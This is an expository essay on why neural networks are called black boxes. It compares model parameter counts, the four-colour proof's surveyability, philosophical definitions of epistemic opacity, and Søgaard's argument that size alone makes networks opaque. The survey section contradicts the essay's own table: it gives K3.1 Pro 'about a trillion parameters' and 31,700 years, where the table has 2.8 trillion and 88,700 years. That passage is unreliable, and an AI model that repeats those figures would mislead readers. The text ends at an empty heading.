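# The black-box problem in machine learning and the claim that models are too large to survey

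## What a black-box model is and how large present networks are

In machine learning, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see without understanding how it gets from one to the other. The usual examples are neural networks, which are used in present chatbots, image classifiers and medical screening tools. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) discusses a program that detects skin cancer in photographs. Physicians can interpret its results, and in many cases verify them, but cannot explain how the program produced them.

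A neural network consists of arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can print every number in it. The usual explanation for why it is still a black box is that it contains too many numbers. Durán and Jongsma define black boxes as algorithms "that humans cannot survey". A process is surveyable if people can check every step by hand in a reasonable time, and large networks fall far short of that standard. How far short depends on what one counts, which is easier to see with a network small enough to write out in full.

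### A network with nine parameters

A simple spam filter might have two inputs, the number of links in a message and a 1 or a 0 for whether the sender is in the address book. The inputs feed a middle layer of two units, A and B. Each unit multiplies each input by a number of its own, adds the products and one further number, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Without a rule like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. An output unit combines the results of A and B into a score in the same way, but without the zero rule. A score near 1 means spam, and a score near 0 means a legitimate message.

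Engineers call the multipliers and the added numbers parameters, or weights. This network has nine parameters. The middle layer has four multipliers and two added numbers, and the output has two multipliers and one added number.

Suppose a message from a known sender contains three links, so the inputs are 3 and 1. Unit A has the multipliers 0.5 and −1, unit B has −0.2 and 0.4, and both have an added number of 0. Unit A computes 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. Unit B computes −0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, which becomes 0. The output unit, with multipliers 2 and 1 and an added number of −0.4, computes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the filter rates the message as more likely spam than not. This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and here it took six multiplications and six additions.

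In a real network, the parameters start as random values and training corrects them a little at a time, so nobody chooses them. The message above came from a friend, so the right score was 0 and the output was 0.6 too high. The standard rule shifts each parameter in proportion to its share in the error. For the output multiplier attached to unit A, that share is the error times A's signal, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier drops from 2 to 1.97. That change alone lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.585. The multiplier attached to unit B doesn't change, because B's signal was 0. Training then repeats the process with the next message.

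Large networks learn the same way, but from small batches of examples instead of single ones. Søgaard points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that the outcome is often extremely sensitive to the order of the examples. The final numbers therefore depend on chance as well as on the data.

A large language model applies this machinery to text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, mostly pieces of words, and swaps each for an integer from a fixed list. *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026) says this list usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. The model turns each integer into a long row of numbers, runs the rows through a stack of layers, and scores every token on the list as a candidate for the next one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a page of prose takes several hundred forward passes.

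### The plan, the numbers and the arithmetic

People who complain that a model is too large to check may mean its architecture, its parameters, or the computations behind a given output. These three differ greatly in size.

A model's architecture is its wiring plan. It fixes how many layers there are, how wide they are and what feeds into what, but not the values of the parameters. The spam filter's architecture can be described in one sentence, and the description is still short for a very large model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest models that anyone can download, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, summarises the design in about twenty lines of a table. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) fits the design into one figure and describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with about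 48 billion parameters. K3 has nearly sixty times as many. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had 102 such drawings by September 2026, each with a compact fact sheet.

Model architectures now take longer to describe. In 2022 and 2023, a language model was a simple stack of identical modules, as Barber (2026) recalls in *LLMs are complicated now*. Current designs mix several kinds of layer and send different tokens down different routes. But engineers still had to write down every part of these designs to build them, so other people can learn how they are put together.

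Nobody wrote the parameters by hand, and they make up most of the model. Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, shows how much depends on them. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, it is K3 after a great deal of further training, and the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot also replaced some layers with a type that handles long texts more efficiently, so the two plans are not quite identical. But the total number of parameters is the same, and someone who had studied only the plan of K3.1 Pro could not predict what it writes.

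The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the model performs new multiplications and additions for every token it generates. A person checking one output by hand would have to work through these computations.

### Where the parameter counts come from

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is old by the field's standards, but its blocks are all the same size, so its total size is easy to calculate. The model's width, d, is the length of the row of numbers that represents each token. GPT-3 and nearly all its successors are transformers, and each block of a transformer has two main parts.

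The attention part lets the row for one token take in information from the rows for other tokens. It uses four square grids of parameters, each d by d. Three of them turn the rows into what engineers call queries, keys and values, which settle what each token draws from which others, and the last one processes the result. That makes 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part works on each row separately: it stretches the row to four times its width and then squeezes it back, with one grid of d by 4d and another of 4d by d. That makes 8d². So:

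parameters per block ≈ 4d² + 8d² = 12d²

GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so each block has about 1.81 billion parameters, and its 96 blocks have about 174 billion. The table that turns tokens into rows adds about 0.6 billion, and the total rounds to the 175 billion OpenAI reported.

All of that follows from two numbers, 96 and 12,288. Doubling d quadruples the parameter count without lengthening the description of the architecture.

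GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, while K3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of them. In such a model, engineers replace the single feed-forward part of a block with many smaller ones, called experts. They also add a router, a small set of parameters that scores the experts for each token, and only the top scorers run. K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them have 896 experts each. The router picks 16 per token, and two shared experts run every time. Because an idle expert takes up storage but no computing time, developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token.

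Most of K3's total parameter count can be calculated from the figures on its model card. If each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072, as the type of unit listed on the card implies, it has about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.72 trillion parameters, or about 97% of the stated 2.8 trillion. Only 104 billion parameters, which engineers call active, take part in processing a token, so nearly all the experts are idle at any moment.

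TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same two figures for K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, for Moonshot's flagship of the year before. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active, according to the label in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

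| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Operations per token | Time to read all parameters at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 billion | 5,500 years |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion | 31,700 years |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 110 billion | 34,900 years |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 88,700 years |

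The table has no row for Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. The models in the table that came after GPT-3 are open-weight, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines as meaning that anyone can download the trained weights and run them. Claude and GPT are available only through an API, so customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. The table may therefore omit the largest models in use, but the abilities of the models it lists are at or near the current best. On December 3, 2026, Raschka found that K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the index he used, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

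### How long a survey would take

K3.1 Pro has about a trillion parameters. Someone who read one parameter a second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read them all.

A million people dividing the work and reading around the clock could, in theory, get through K3.1 Pro in 32 days. But each would see only one millionth of the model, and it is unclear what any of them would learn from it.

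Checking a step is harder than reading, because it means redoing the arithmetic. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, because each multiplier brings one multiplication and one addition, as in the spam filter. This leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. For K3.1 Pro, the total is about 208 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, a person would need 6,600 years to check a single token and about 3.3 million years to check an answer of 500 tokens. Most people take longer than a second to multiply two decimals by hand, so the actual times would be longer.

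The table also shows that "large" is ambiguous. K3.1 Pro has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does about 40% less arithmetic per token. Whether it is harder to survey depends on what the survey is for. To check how the model produced one token, a person could skip every expert that the router did not select. To support a claim about how the model behaves in general, that person would also need to check the idle experts, since other tokens use different ones. The router in a single layer can choose 16 of 896 experts in about 7 × 10³³ different ways. Whatever is counted, the job is far beyond human reach, so the bare claim that nobody can survey these models is settled.

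### Secrecy, skill and scale

People also call algorithms opaque for reasons unrelated to the length of the calculation. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity, which Durán and Jongsma summarise. The first is secrecy, when a company or state does not disclose how an algorithm works. The second is a lack of technical skill, as when a patient or judge cannot understand source code. The third is the nature of machine-learning algorithms combined with the scale at which they must run to be useful.

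Opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill has obvious remedies, even if they are hard to get. A company can publish what it keeps secret, and people can study or hire someone who has. Durán and Jongsma set both kinds aside because, they argue, only the opacity of scale and complexity bears directly on an algorithm's methods and on what anyone can know about them. The same restriction makes sense when asking whether size is what makes a model a black box.

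K3.1 Pro is a convenient example for that purpose. Its weights are on a public download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and many engineers know how to run them. Some secrecy remains. Lambert counts the Kimi models only as open-weight, because he reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well. Without these, an outsider cannot retrace how the parameters got their values. But the file contains everything needed to compute an output from a given input. If K3.1 Pro is still opaque to an expert who has downloaded it, the cause is neither secrecy nor ignorance of programming.

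Some would say that a neural network isn't opaque. When the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", Hill replied in *Bigger than a Blackbox* that people know exactly how deep learning works, and that a network is a "number-crunching white box". Her example is a classifier that recognises dogs. People search its units for a wet nose or a pair of ears, find neither, and call it mysterious, even though there was never any reason to expect training to produce features that humans have names for. Søgaard, in a paper on where the opacity of networks comes from, grants in a footnote that in a sense they "are not opaque at all".

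Hill is right about the arithmetic. Every parameter of K3.1 Pro is open to inspection, a schoolchild could do each operation in its forward pass, and a computer can print all the intermediate results. But Burrell, in the passage that Søgaard quotes, complained that the person who receives a classification rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" the algorithm arrived at it. The only complete answer anyone can give to why K3.1 Pro produced one word rather than another is a list of about 208 billion operations. Nobody can read that list, and it is far from clear that someone who could would then know why the model produced that word.

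## How a requirement on mathematical proofs became a definition of opacity

The demand that people be able to check every step is older than today's neural networks and comes from the philosophy of mathematics. In the notes that became *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. He meant something narrower than philosophers now mean by the word. Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, reads him as meaning that people can reproduce the proof with certainty, in the way they reproduce a picture. Anyone can copy a pattern of seven strokes and compare the copy with the original, but seven thousand strokes don't make a pattern that people can reproduce this way.

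Wittgenstein used the requirement that proofs be surveyable against attempts to rebuild mathematics on logic or set theory. He argued that proofs in such systems become patterns so long that it is unclear when two of them are the same, and that making them manageable again requires concepts and procedures from outside the system. His point concerned the foundations of arithmetic. The word "surveyable" acquired its present meaning only after a proof appeared that really was too long to check.

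### The proof that needed a computer

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border get different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are, using a strategy from Alfred Kempe's failed attempt of 1879. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, meaning one with the fewest countries. Kempe showed that every map of the relevant kind contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. He then tried to show that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain any such country, because an even smaller map would then need five colours too. If both claims hold, no map needs five colours.

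Kempe's argument broke down for the country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken explain that they repaired it by replacing his four simple arrangements with about 1,500 complicated ones, which they call configurations. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if one can prove that the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain it. The theorem follows from an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible.

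The proof used a computer to check reducibility. For the simplest kind of reducibility, the program goes through every colouring of the ring of countries around a configuration and checks that each one extends to the countries inside, if necessary after some swaps of colours. A ring of 11 countries has 7,381 colourings. Each further country roughly triples the number, so a ring of 14, the largest size in the proof, has about 199,000. According to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Appel and Haken estimated that checking one of the harder configurations by hand would take someone about five years of 40-hour weeks. If all of them were that hard, which they weren't, the whole job would take about 7,400 years. That is close to the 6,600 years, without sleep, that a person would need to check a single token from K3.1 Pro.

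Sources give different numbers of configurations because the list kept shrinking. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. Appel and Haken then removed repeats and configurations that contained another one on the list. The version they published in December 1977 had 1,482, and they later got down to 1,405. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give 1,834, which is probably a count from between the preprint and the published version. In later proofs, Neil Robertson and three colleagues used 633 in the 1990s, and John Steinberger used 2,832 in 2008 because he restricted himself to the simplest kind of reducibility. Appel and Haken never aimed for the shortest possible list, since one configuration can take more computing time than the dozen it replaces.

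The other half of the proof, the argument that the set is unavoidable, was done by hand. Appel and Haken thought a person could check it in a couple of months, and the journal's referees did so from their notes. The referees checked the reducibility half with an independent computer program.

The half of the proof that people could in principle check by hand caused more worry than the computer's half, because it was hard to check reliably. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. Robertson's group gave up on the details of the old proof after a week. Wilson reports that the complicated manual argument worried them more than the computer's part, and they used a computer for both halves of their own proof. In 2004 Georges Gonthier used the proof-checking program Coq to verify a formal version of that proof.

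### Whether mathematicians know the theorem by experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made surveyability an issue for computer proofs in 1979. He called a proof surveyable if and only if mathematicians can definitively check it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, takes this to mean checking by hand, a condition that Appel and Haken's proof fails.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct Tymoczko's argument about the four-colour proof. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable, meaning that it can be written out in a formal language. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, so people have to trust a computer. This trust rests on experience with machines. The argument for the theorem therefore needs the premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. Pure reasoning cannot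 establish this premise, just as it cannot establish that a thermometer works. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition known a posteriori, that is, from experience. Mathematics could then no longer claim greater certainty than natural science.

Secco and Pereira complain that he used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They suggest O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Despite its reputation, the four-colour proof is globally surveyable, because its plan fits into a paragraph and a reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem.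 But nobody can check the members of the set one by one without a machine. The mathematician Ian Stewart also complained that the proof gives no reason why such a set should exist, so that the theorem looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". More checking would not have answered this complaint.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces an argument that is too hard for someone else to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. The same holds if a computer uses the usual methods and nobody can follow the result. It may contain an error, but that would make the proof incorrect without changing the meaning of "proof". Teller seems right about the word, but his reply leaves open how anyone knows that this particular proof is correct, which was the more interesting half of Tymoczko's argument.

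Tyler Burge answered that half in 1998, and Duede and Davey defend his answer. Burge starts with memory. A mathematician who proves a lemma in the morning and uses it in the afternoon relies on remembering the proof, but she doesn't first test whether her memory is reliable. She infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, and her memory only makes that reasoning available. Burge concludes that she is entitled to the lemma a priori, on purely rational grounds, although she would lose the entitlement if she found out she had misremembered.

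Burge then puts Appel and Haken's computer in the same category as memory. The program went through the cases as they would have done, but faster and without tiring. Their ground for believing the theorem is the reasoning the machine carried out for them, so they don't need Tymoczko's premise about the reliability of computers. They only need to have had no reason to think the machine was faulty. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people have good inductive grounds for believing the next announcement, but not the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had.

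Dag Prawitz instead sides with Tymoczko that people know the four-color theorem only a posteriori, though he adds that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. On Burge's account, the proof's length does no harm because Appel and Haken knew which procedure the program was following. That condition matters for everything that came later, and the genius's reasoning would fail it even if it were short.

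### Humphreys on computer simulations

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, brought the problem from mathematics into the empirical sciences. A computer simulation calculates how a system such as the climate changes over time by approximately solving a model's equations, step by step. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys wrote that in many simulations the relationship between the initial and final states is epistemically opaque because most of the steps in between are "not open to direct inspection and verification".

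Five years later, Humphreys (2009) gave a general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a reply to two philosophers who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know some of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process". The opacity is essential if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

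A single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque in the weaker sense, and a process that is opaque to a student on Monday may no longer be by Friday. Humphreys thought essential opacity was new. Before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the path from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that people had no access to the details. They had long divided up work that was too much for one person, but even a group could not reproduce the computation in most simulations.

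Essential opacity still depends on the methods available. A simple pendulum has a tractable model, but for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, scientists have to solve the equations numerically on a computer. Humphreys says the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found new functions that solved such equations exactly. Scientists would then have a shorter way to the answer, although the pendulum itself would be no simpler.

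The definition doesn't specify which elements of a process are relevant. Humphreys says this depends on the kind of process, and that in a mathematical proof one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Beisbart objects that this makes it unclear what an agent has to know. The definition also covers less than the problem Humphreys describes around it, because it mentions only knowing, while he writes of an inability to "know and understand" the details of a computation. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it, even after checking every line.

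### Opacity as a justification too long to check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, rewrote Humphreys's definition, replacing its parts with clearer terms. They begin with "epistemically relevant elements", arguing that a process with such elements serves as a justification and so is more than a series of events in a machine. It leads from premises to a conclusion, and its relevant elements are the steps of the argument.

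They next distinguish two ways someone can fail to know a step. She may have no access to it, for example because the computer produces and discards steps faster than she can follow. Or she may have access to all the steps but be unable to check them against the rules. For the second case they borrow Tymoczko's idea of surveyability, and define a surveyable justification as one that is "finite in length and checkable in finite time". They then call a process epistemically opaque to X at time t if and only if X, at t, "doesn't have access to and can't survey" every step in the justification.

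Read literally, this wording has two problems. Any calculation that ends is finite, including the 208 billion operations behind one token from K3.1 Pro, so it would count as surveyable. Durán and Formanek respond that how much finitude is allowed depends on the agent, which in practice means a reasonable amount of time for a human being. The "and" is more awkward, because it suggests that a process is opaque only if X both lacks access to the steps and cannot survey them. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can have a computer print every intermediate result, which looks like access, so on this reading the model would not count as opaque. The surrounding discussion makes it fairly clear that either failure is meant to suffice. Their version of essential opacity is better in this respect, because it applies if and only if X cannot, given X's nature, both have access to the relevant elements and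 survey them.

The word "impossible" in that version needs an interpretation too. If it means logically impossible, no process is essentially opaque, since there is no contradiction in a person checking a trillion steps. If it means impossible given the essence of X, the definition depends on what essences are, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. If it means physically impossible, the definition depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, on which people act in finite time and space and have finite mental capacities. By that standard, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

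Their example of a process that isn't opaque is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows how the processor's circuits work. The programmer doesn't have to trace every electrical signal. If she already understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, she may treat its result as justified and count it as one step. So the length of a justification depends partly on what the person already knows. Burge credited Appel and Haken with something similar on a much larger scale, because they understood the procedure and left its execution to the machine.

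Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, because well-designed software consists of modules that people can check and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity. Programmers deliberately hide lower-level details so that they can ignore them when working at a higher level, and nobody could write large programs otherwise. Durán and Formanek still think scientists can trust simulations, and they propose basing that trust on evidence of reliability from outside the computation, a view they call computational reliabilism.

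### The algorithm halted midway

Three years later Durán, writing with Jongsma, applied the definition to medicine. They call black boxes algorithms that humans cannot survey, meaning that "no human or group of humans can closely examine" such a system to determine its inner states. They apply this both to the algorithm as a script and to the process that runs on the computer.

Durán and Jongsma ask the reader to imagine halting a running algorithm at an arbitrary point. People could not say what state the algorithm was in before the halt or is in now, meaning the values of its variables and the relations between them, and they could not predict any state it would reach if it continued. Durán and Jongsma say this is because people can store only so much in their heads and can reliably handle even less of it, they calculate slowly and make mistakes, and the algorithms are extremely complex.

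The nine-parameter spam filter passes this test easily, because a person can work through its calculation by hand in a few lines. Suppose someone stops it just after unit A has finished with the three-link message. The current result is 0.5, which the filter computed as 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1. Next, unit B will get −0.2 and pass on 0, and the final score will be 0.6.

If someone stopped K3.1 Pro halfway through computing a single token, a person doing one operation a second would need about 3,300 years to retrace the arithmetic up to that point, and as long again to work out the rest. But a programmer with the weights can print the numbers at that point, rerun the earlier steps and let the model continue. The example is therefore correct only if it is about what people can do without the machine's help. In that case, more people or better training would make little difference.

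This way of thinking probably caught on because surveyability replaces the vague complaint that a model is a "black box" with a question that usually has a definite answer. Nobody needs a theory of understanding or explanation to see that 208 billion operations are too many to check. The definition also relies on human limits of memory, speed and accuracy, which are hard to dispute because anyone who has done long division has met them. And because it covers a proof from 1976, a climate simulation and a program that looks for skin cancer, philosophers could apply decades of argument about the earlier cases to the newest one.

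### What changed between the proof and the network

Such a broad definition also leaves out differences between these cases. Appel and Haken devised the tests that their program ran, and climate scientists choose the equations that a simulation solves, but nobody chose the parameters of a trained network. Durán and Jongsma note this difference when they write that, unlike an algorithm built from explicit decision rules, black boxes typically learn from labelled data and don't follow well-understood rules. But their definition depends only on whether humans can survey the algorithm, so Appel and Haken's program is as much a black box as the skin-cancer detector.

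If Appel and Haken had halted their program, they could not have recited the contents of the computer's memory, but Duede and Davey point out that they could in principle have said something like "the computer is now considering basic map #734", and that it had reached a certain stage in checking it. They knew what the program had done so far and what it would do next, in terms that made sense to a mathematician. By contrast, an engineer who halts a language model can report which token and which layer it is working on, but generally can't say what the layer is doing with the token beyond the arithmetic.

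Newman's remedy does not obviously apply here either. Engineers can split a program into modules because they decide what each part is for. In a neural network, they decide this only for the architecture, and training determines what the parameters do.

A complete check would also establish less for a simulation or a trained network than for a proof. If someone verified every step of the four-colour proof, the theorem would have to be true. Someone who verified every step of a simulation would know that it had solved the model's equations to a good approximation, though the model might still misrepresent the climate. For the skin-cancer detector, the same check would show that the computer had multiplied and added correctly, but a mole it flagged as cancerous could still be harmless. Durán and Formanek treated the steps of a computation as steps of a justification. This fits a proof well,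 but it is much less clear that a multiplication inside a trained network justifies any conclusion about a patient's skin.

Duede and Davey bring the cases together in a thought experiment. They describe Appel and Haken's task as checking that 1,834 graphs, which are maps redrawn as points and connecting lines, can be coloured with four colours. This simplifies what the program did, but it doesn't affect their point. In their experiment, a mathematician trains a neural network on graphs for which the answer is already known, and it then classifies every test graph correctly. She runs it on the 1,834 graphs, and it classifies all of them as four-colourable in about a minute, whereas the original program took more than a month.

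Nobody could survey either computation by hand. Duede and Davey still hold that Appel and Haken knew their result through reasoning. In their view, the mathematician who uses the network can rely at best on a strong track record, as with Burge's genius, unless she adds something like a program that checks proofs. She can find out which graph the network is processing, but she doesn't know the procedure by which it produces its answer. This would still be true if the network needed far fewer operations than Appel and Haken's program did.

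## The view that networks are opaque because they are large

Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues that size is enough to make a network opaque. He has found no small model in the literature that is opaque in the same way, and he would probably doubt that a network could stay opaque if it needed very little arithmetic. His argument depends on separating two complaints that people usually treat as one.

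On his definition, a network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts an output from an input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer. An expert would explain the spam filter's predictions in terms of links and senders, and its parameters in terms of the earlier messages that pushed unit A's first multiplier to 0.5. Because both definitions concern experts, they leave out what *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls perspectival opacity, which arises only for some users of an algorithm.

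### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for neural networks' opacity. Networks have a great many parameters (size). They compute with continuous values instead of discrete symbols (continuity), and their outputs don't change in fixed proportion to their inputs (nonlinearity). They rely on internal quantities that nobody has given a meaning (instrumentality), and they learn from small batches of examples in a particular order (incrementality).

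To find what makes networks opaque, Søgaard takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is sufficient for opacity. He adds properties rather than removing them because a network with several sources of opacity can stay opaque when one is removed. Similarly, shortening the sentences in a book won't make it easy to read if its topic is also difficult.

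He starts with two small models, a decision tree and a Naive Bayes classifier. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions learned from data, and his example labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. A Naive Bayes classifier records how often each feature occurs in each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent. Suppose the two classes are equally common, class 1 is 90% boxes and 10% cylinders, and class 0 is half boxes and half cylinders. A box then has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, of belonging to class 1, and a cylinder has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The classifier therefore labels boxes 1 and cylinders 0, and anyone with the training data can work out its parameters by counting.

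### What happens when a transparent model grows

Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to say that a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters is still transparent, because its parameters don't interact and a person could go through them one by one and pick out those that matter. He responds with the example of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight and four. People can still say that these eight words outweigh those four. As reviews get longer, there are eventually more deciding words than anyone can hold in short-term memory, and often no short list of words is enough to determine the classification. A decision tree with millions of nested questions would be too large to follow for a similar reason.

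So size is enough to produce inference-opacity but not training-opacity. Each parameter of the enormous Naive Bayes model is still a frequency that someone can compute from the data, so any one parameter wouldn't be hard to explain, even though the whole model would be hard to predict.

The film example doesn't cleanly test the effect of model size, because it lengthens the review while the model stays the same. A classifier with a vocabulary of 100,000 words may store 200,000 frequencies, but the usual version needs only those for the words in the review. A person could therefore explain its verdict on a six-word review however large the vocabulary was. The difficulty depends on how many factors go into a single output. Søgaard can reply that his definition concerns why the model predicts as it does in general, and that a general answer would have to cover the whole vocabulary. But then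 the difficulty lies in explaining the model as a whole rather than a particular verdict.

Size also makes it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same thing. Swapping units A and B in the spam filter, along with all their multipliers, changes the file but not the scores. Ten units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Søgaard gives this figure for ten parameters, but a swap preserves the function only if it moves whole units.

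### Continuous values, thresholds and units without names

Continuous values don't by themselves make a model opaque. A small naive Bayes model uses continuous probabilities and is transparent, as is a decision tree that splits on whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15. If Søgaard is right, engineers who round a network's parameters to two values in the hope of making it readable will get a network that is just as opaque.

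Nonlinearity fares no better, since the coloured-box tree is nonlinear and easy to follow. The zero rule in the spam filter is nonlinear too, but Søgaard points out that people deal with such thresholds whenever they pay income tax. An obvious worry is that one threshold is easy and a chain of them is not, so he chains two:

- If x is above 30, f(x) = 3x + 4. Otherwise f(x) = x.
- If f(x) is above 15, g(x) = 4f(x) + 3. Otherwise g(x) = x.

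For x up to 15, neither threshold applies and the result is x. Between 15 and 30, only the second applies and the result is 4x + 3. Above 30, both apply and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3, or 12x + 19. An input of 10 gives 10, an input of 20 gives 83 and an input of 40 gives 499. A longer chain would be harder to trace, but Søgaard says the difficulty would come from its length, which is a form of size.

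Søgaard's case against instrumentality is weaker. Some philosophers complain that the units inside a network have no inherent meaning. He replies that scientists combine variables all the time. Mass is volume times density, and a decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to read than one that splits on colour. But physicists gave mass a name because it turns up in many laws. A unit that adds 0.7 times a patient's age to −3.1 times a blood reading may correspond to nothing anyone has a use for. The mass example shows that a compound variable can be easy to understand, but not that such a unit would be.

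Naming a model's parameters doesn't guarantee that people will understand them either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines "decomposability" as the property that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and he warns against relying on it. In a linear model of flu risk, the vaccination parameter may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Someone who read that parameter as the vaccine's effect could get the direction wrong.

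### The order of the training data

How a network came to have its parameters makes no difference to inference-opacity. Søgaard asks the reader to imagine a trained network and a second network whose random initial parameters happen to be exactly the same, which is extremely unlikely but possible. The two networks must be equally easy or hard to explain, although the second was never trained on any data.

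The order of the examples matters for training-opacity, and a model with one parameter is enough to show why. Suppose the model outputs w times its input, w starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. There are two training examples, both with an input of 1, but the correct answer is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Training on the first example raises w to 0.5, and training on the second then lowers it to 0.25. In the opposite order, the second example leaves w at 0, because the output is already correct, and the first then raises it to 0.5. A model that averaged the two answers would get 0.5 in either order.

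Søgaard concludes that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because training has adjusted each parameter using thousands or millions of examples, and usually nobody has recorded their order. He makes an exception for incremental algorithms that provably reach the same result whatever order the examples come in, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, agree that the number of parameters isn't what makes training hard to understand, but they don't think a missing training record explains it either. Researchers often have the algorithm, the data and the source code, and still can't predict even the rough course of a training run. In one experiment they cite, changing a single training image in a way no human could see flipped a model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. In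 another, the method of drawing the random starting values changed the test error by up to 12%. Søgaard, by contrast, says that what led a network to its parameters is inaccessible only when the training history is missing.

The one-parameter model suggests that both accounts leave something out. It learns incrementally, and its final value depends on the order of its training steps, but anyone who knows the order can explain that value completely because there were only two steps. With ten million steps, even a perfect record would be a computation too long for anyone to survey. So a long training history seems to make training opaque in much the same way that a large number of parameters makes inference opaque.

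Søgaard's own results are as follows.

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the result is guaranteed not to depend on order |

### All five at once

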